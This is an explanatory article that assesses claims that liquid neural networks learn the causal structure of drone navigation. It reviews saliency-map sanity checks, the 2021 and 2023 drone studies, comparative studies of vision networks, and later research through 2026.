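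In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of saliency maps for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they compared a properly trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which could only guess on new images. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed the same however many layers were random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that many methods gave sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that had learned only random labels. Researchers still use the weight test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

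Adebayo and colleagues do not list VisualBackProp, but the result of the first step of the weight-randomisation test is known for the drone networks. Randomising the weights of the recurrent controller would wreck the steering but leave the saliency map of any given image unchanged. Randomising the convolutional layers might change the map. Vorbach and colleagues do not report such a test, so it is unclear how much a bright red cube would stand out in the maps of an untrained network.

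Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied networks that act rather than classify. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps, and found that only three had further experimental support. They then tested some similar claims by changing the game. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the maps strongly marked a gap in the wall, as if the agent had learned to aim for it. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the marking did not reliably follow the gap.

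Their second example is closer to the drone. In the game Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the score display. When Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, the agent played worse by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Because agents can behave quite differently while their maps look alike, interpretations of the maps need to be tested by experiment. The result does not carry over directly to the drone, since these agents learned by trial and error and had no recurrent memory, and their maps were made with other methods.

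### A direct test

A direct test would carry out the interventions from the clearing example in the simulator. Take a recorded flight, render it again with one thing changed, and feed both versions to the same trained network. The output is a direction, so the effect of the change is the angle between the two commands:

Δ = arccos(u · u′)

Here u is the command on the original images and u′ is the command on the altered ones, both expressed as vectors of length one. The team can also run the expert, its path-planning program, in the altered scene to get the right answer.

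| Change | Network that has learned the causes | Confused network |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cube, keep the scenery | Command turns as the expert's does | Command changes little |
| Replace distant scenery, keep the cube and nearby obstacles | Command changes little | Command changes |
| Put a tree in the drone's path | Command turns to avoid it | Command changes little |
| Keep the latest image, change the motion before it | Command changes little | Command follows the earlier motion |

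Removing or recolouring the cube would give more detail about what the network uses. If the command stays the same when the cube is removed, the network was not using the cube, at least at that moment. If the command changes when the cube turns green, the network was relying on its colour, which would not be a mistake in this task because red marked the target in training.

A recurrent network's state may still reflect the cube's old position after the cube is moved. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on such agents for this reason. The simplest solution is to reset the state and place the cube in its new position from the first frame. Moving the cube partway through would instead measure how quickly each network responds.

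The team had most of what this test requires. They could place the cube wherever they liked, move it during a flight and change the weather, and they released their code and data. The chase is a partial version of the first row of the table, since the cube moves while the forest stays still. All five networks kept up with the cube in at least 38% of flights, which suggests that the NCP was not the only one responding to it.

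## Later tests and reception, 2021 to 2026

MIT CSAIL's October 2021 announcement of the drone paper used the strongest version of the claim, saying the researchers had shown that a certain type of network learns the "true cause-and-effect structure" of a navigation task. Hasani called the 2020 lane-keeping result "a cool observation, but we didn't quantify it", and said the team had since looked for the mathematical principles behind it. He said the new results show "how causality can emerge from the choice of a neural network". The announcement gave chasing a moving object through a rainstorm as an example of a task at which NCPs beat every other network, but the NCP's lead in that task was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

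A year later, Hasani and Lechner published evidence that the choice of network can matter much less than this suggests, although they tested vision networks rather than liquid ones.

### Lechner's study of 21 vision networks

In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (2022), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues compared 21 networks that steer a car from camera images. Nine were convolutional, and the other 12 cut the image into patches, as vision transformers do. They studied the "causality gap", their term for the difficulty of moving from open-loop training to closed-loop driving. The term is broader than causal confusion because it also covers cars that leave the road through compounding errors.

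The team trained every network the same way, on summer and winter drives from about five hours of recordings. They searched for the best learning rate and regularisation for each network separately, then trained it for 600,000 steps on images with randomly altered brightness and colour. The training also included recovery data, in which the car points the wrong way and the network has to learn to correct its heading.

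The networks then steered at constant speed through a simulator built from real recordings, and each network made 200 drives in each condition. The summer and winter tests used recordings that the team had kept out of training.

| Condition | In training? | Crashes, best network | Crashes, worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Winter | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Autumn | No | 0% | 32% |
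| Spring | No | 12% | 36% |
| Night | No | 16% | 67% |

No network crashed in any of the 8,400 summer and winter drives, but every network crashed in at least some of the unfamiliar conditions. gMLP-S had the fewest crashes overall and none in autumn, but it crashed in 29% of spring drives, compared with 12% for a plain seven-layer convolutional network. The team also trained all 21 networks to imitate an expert program at 13 Atari games, and no architecture was consistently best at those either. In Pong, most networks came close to the expert's score, but gMLP-S lost every point.

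Lechner and his co-authors conclude that "no new architecture is needed" to close the gap in familiar conditions. For unfamiliar conditions, they suggest looking at the diversity of the training data rather than the architecture.

This doesn't refute the 2021 paper, because the team tested no liquid network. The driving networks also had no memory, so they could not have copied the expert's previous action as a recurrent network can. In the conclusion, the team lists continuous recurrent mechanisms, including its own, as a possible direction for future work. But the study shows that large differences between architectures can disappear once each is carefully tuned and given recovery data. The team cites the 2021 paper only as evidence that long training helps networks to generalise, and not among the causal approaches it reviews, although four of the study's six authors had also worked on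 the 2021 paper.

In the conference version, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (2024), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues identify scale as the strongest factor under distribution shift, whatever the architecture. The 2022 results already suggested this, since the larger network crashed less in six of the eight families the team tested at two sizes. The team predicts that robots trained by imitation will use larger and larger models. This is awkward for advocates of liquid networks, whose main attraction is that a few dozen neurons are supposed to be enough.

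### Real drones in unfamiliar places

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, again including Lechner, moved the experiment from the simulator to a real quadcopter. A human pilot flew the drone towards targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter, and the networks learned to reproduce the pilot's commands from the camera images. In the main test, a network had to fly the drone about 10 metres to a red camping chair, then stay within two metres of it for 10 seconds with the chair in the middle of the picture.

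The team tested the NCP and a newer liquid model, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), which needs no equation solver. Its state after a time t is

x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h

Here f, g and h are small neural networks that take the current state and the input, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The new state is a blend of g and h that shifts towards h over time when f is positive. The blend is half and half at t = 0. At t = 1, it is 12% g and 88% h if f = 2, but 38% g and 62% h if f = 0.5. The input therefore still controls how fast the neuron responds, as in an LTC. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, CfCs match the accuracy of LTCs with much less computation.

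Each network made 40 flights in each of four places. The Alternative Woods were a nearby spot with a different background, the Urban Lawn was on MIT's campus, and the Urban Patio was a brick terrace where other chairs, some of them red, served as decoys.

| Model | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
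| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CfC's results away from the woods are the best evidence for liquid networks in either drone study. The CfC reached the chair 36 times on the lawn and 27 times on the patio, compared with 25 and 11 for the LSTM. If the two networks were equally good, a gap as large as the one on the lawn would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred comparisons, and a gap as large as the one on the patio would be even less likely.

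The NCP's results are weaker. It had 23 successes on the lawn to the LSTM's 25. On the patio it had 21 to the LSTM's 11, a gap that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Only the CfC was clearly ahead on the lawn, although Chahine and colleagues write that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks".

This matters for the causal claim because the 2021 proof is about the LTC's differential equation, which the NCP uses and the CfC only approximates. Chahine and colleagues apply the result to liquid networks in general and give no separate proof for the CfC. The CfC's formula, which blends two candidate states using a gate that depends on the input, also looks much like the gating in an LSTM. If the property proved in 2021 explained the CfC's robustness, the NCP should have done as well as the CfC on the lawn.

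The comparison was fairer than those in many such studies. The team tuned every architecture with the same automatic search and gave each the same extra training data, including artificial approaches to the target made by cropping still images more and more tightly. But it apparently flew only one final model of each kind, so an LSTM or CfC from another training run might have done better or worse. As in 2021, the team also left out the ordinary continuous-time recurrent network, so the flights can't show whether the variable time constant was what helped.

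### Which tests were interventions?

Flying to the same chair in a new place is an intervention on the scenery. A network that had learned to steer by something in the woods could not do so on the lawn, so the CfC's 90% success rate is good evidence that it did not need the woods. The LSTM's 62.5% would also be hard to explain if it had learned only the background. The test can't identify the cause of the failures, because the light, wind and background all changed together.

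The team also changed the chair on the lawn, turning it 90 or 180 degrees or covering half of it with a black curtain. Turning it halved the LSTM's success rate but lowered the CfC's by only about 10%. The curtain cut the LSTM's rate by 60% and the CfC's by 30%, while the NCP did no worse than before. Chahine and colleagues count these results in favour of liquid networks, and the results do favour them as a test of whether a network still recognises an altered chair. But they are also evidence against causal confusion in the LSTM. Turning the chair would not affect a network that steered by the background, so the LSTM's losses suggest that it was using the chair.

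The test with decoys comes closest to showing what the networks had learned about the target. The team added a blue bin, a yellow chair and two red chairs of a different build to a course with three target chairs. The CfC completed the course in 70% of its attempts (14 of 20), and the LSTM in 30%. However, a separate program controlled part of the flight. It computed each network's saliency map as the drone flew, and once the brightest patch was large enough, it counted the target as reached and flew the drone upwards to look for the next one. A network that steered well could therefore still fail if its saliency map was poor.

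Other flights tested range and tracking. From 20 metres, twice the usual distance, the CfC succeeded in nine of ten flights, the NCP in five, the ODE-RNN in one and the other networks in none. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded in two flights and the NCP in one. When the chair moved around a figure of eight on the lawn, the CfC followed it for 8.8 checkpoints on average and the LSTM for 5.8, excluding flights in which the network never picked up the target. The range test mostly measures how well a network can detect a small chair in the shade, so a network could fail it even if it had learned the correct target.

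In a further test, the team fed each network a recorded flight twice, once as filmed and once with altered images, and calculated how far apart the two resulting paths would end. The CfC's path changed least under noise and under changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. These changes affect the chair and the background alike, so the test doesn't show which one a network relies on. They are also the same four kinds of change that the team had used in training. A network that ignored its camera would have got a perfect score, because its path would not have changed at all. The same procedure would have tested the causal claim directly if the team had replaced only the background or moved only the chair.

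### What the new saliency maps add

The team again used VisualBackProp and again reported that the target stood out more clearly in the liquid networks' maps than in the others. It also found that the extra training data greatly improved every network's maps. A map's clarity therefore depends on the training data as well as on the network's equation.

Chahine and colleagues report that in two of the printed examples, the LSTM's convolutional layers detected the target but the drone still flew incorrectly. They suggest that something in the scene distracted the network, or that its recurrent part did not match what its convolutional layers had learned. This is probably right, and it confirms that a map of the convolutional layers does not show what the controller acts on.

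In their 2023 paper, Chahine and colleagues set out what causal understanding would require. The task determines where the drone should go, and the drone's position determines the images. A network should therefore fly forward because the task calls for it, not because forward motion usually follows images taken while moving forward. It should also ignore anything else in the images that is merely correlated with the right command. They write that with the extra training data, almost all the networks met the first of these conditions. If so, the data, not the liquid equation, protected the networks against copying past motion, the form of causal confusion that most threatens recurrent networks.

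They rely on the 2021 paper for the claim that liquid networks are causal models, which they say was "theoretically shown" there. They also write that their main motivation was "task understanding" and not "causality in the abstract", and that existing causal methods do not suit camera images from a task of unknown structure. They therefore take the causal explanation as given and use the flights to test robustness.

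### Reception

MIT News' announcement of the flights, *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* (2023), repeats that explanation. In it, Daniela Rus attributes the drone's adaptability to "the causal underpinnings of our solutions". Hasani is more careful than in 2021, calling the test scenarios "controlled and straightforward" and asking for much more testing before anyone deploys such systems. The announcement also says that a liquid network's parameters can change after training, but in the published equations the learned weights stay fixed and only the neurons' time constants vary.

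The only outside expert quoted there is Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London. He called the performance "remarkable" and said the approach would help make AI and robots more reliable "if these results are confirmed in other experiments".

Other researchers have mostly restated the results. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021), a survey of scientific simulation published the same month as the conference, repeats the 2021 paper's theory almost unchanged. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a review, lists performance under distribution shift among the key advantages of liquid networks. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) cites the drone flights as a demonstration of this advantage.

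Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) take a different approach to causality in robot navigation in *Causality-Aware Transformer Networks for Robotic Navigation*, which does not cite the 2021 paper. They argue that standard recurrent networks and transformers are poorly suited to navigation, because only the present state and action directly cause the next state. They therefore add a training task in which the network predicts its next view from the current view and action. Adding this task to an existing recurrent model raised its success rate at finding household objects in a simulator from 31% to 48%. They use "causal" in yet another sense, but their comparison isolates the component that is supposed to help, which neither drone study did.

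Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, cite the 2021 paper as one of several attempts to build causal structure into a navigation network, but use nothing from it. In their comparison of earlier work, they mark it as having no real-world test. Their model is an explicit causal graph that people can read and disagree with, with named variables such as the change in the robot's distance from its goal. When the graph predicts that the robot's next movement will look incompetent, a program works out what would happen under slightly different commands and picks a better one. On a real robot in a corridor, this made routes around obstacles more efficient but slightly worsened driving in a straight line.

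No independent team appears to have repeated either the 2021 simulations or the 2023 flights by December 2026. The nearest thing to an outside test is by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, who developed a modified CfC for drones that avoid obstacles using lidar. They compared it in simulation with a standard CfC and an LSTM, with 20 flights per condition:

| Condition | Modified CfC | Standard CfC | LSTM |
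|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commands a second, as in training | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Same, with new lidar data only every fifth step | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| 8 commands a second | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 commands a second | 12 | 10 | Failed |

With normal timing, the three networks were equally successful. The liquid networks held up better when commands or data arrived late, at least partly because their calculations used the actual time elapsed. When Huang and colleagues made the modified network use the usual interval instead, its successes at five commands a second fell from 12 to 5. These results independently support the use of liquid networks as drone controllers, and they support a non-causal explanation of the networks' robustness. They provide little evidence about the 2021 claim, because these networks had no camera and were not trained to imitate an expert, so they could not have learned the wrong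 reasons for an expert's actions.

Liquid AI, the company that Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Rus founded, has moved away from liquid equations in its main language models. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an automated search for a fast design that could run on phones and laptops. The candidates included CfCs, but the resulting design uses short convolutions with a few attention layers. The company's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes LFM2's successor, whose 24 layers are also all convolutions or attention.
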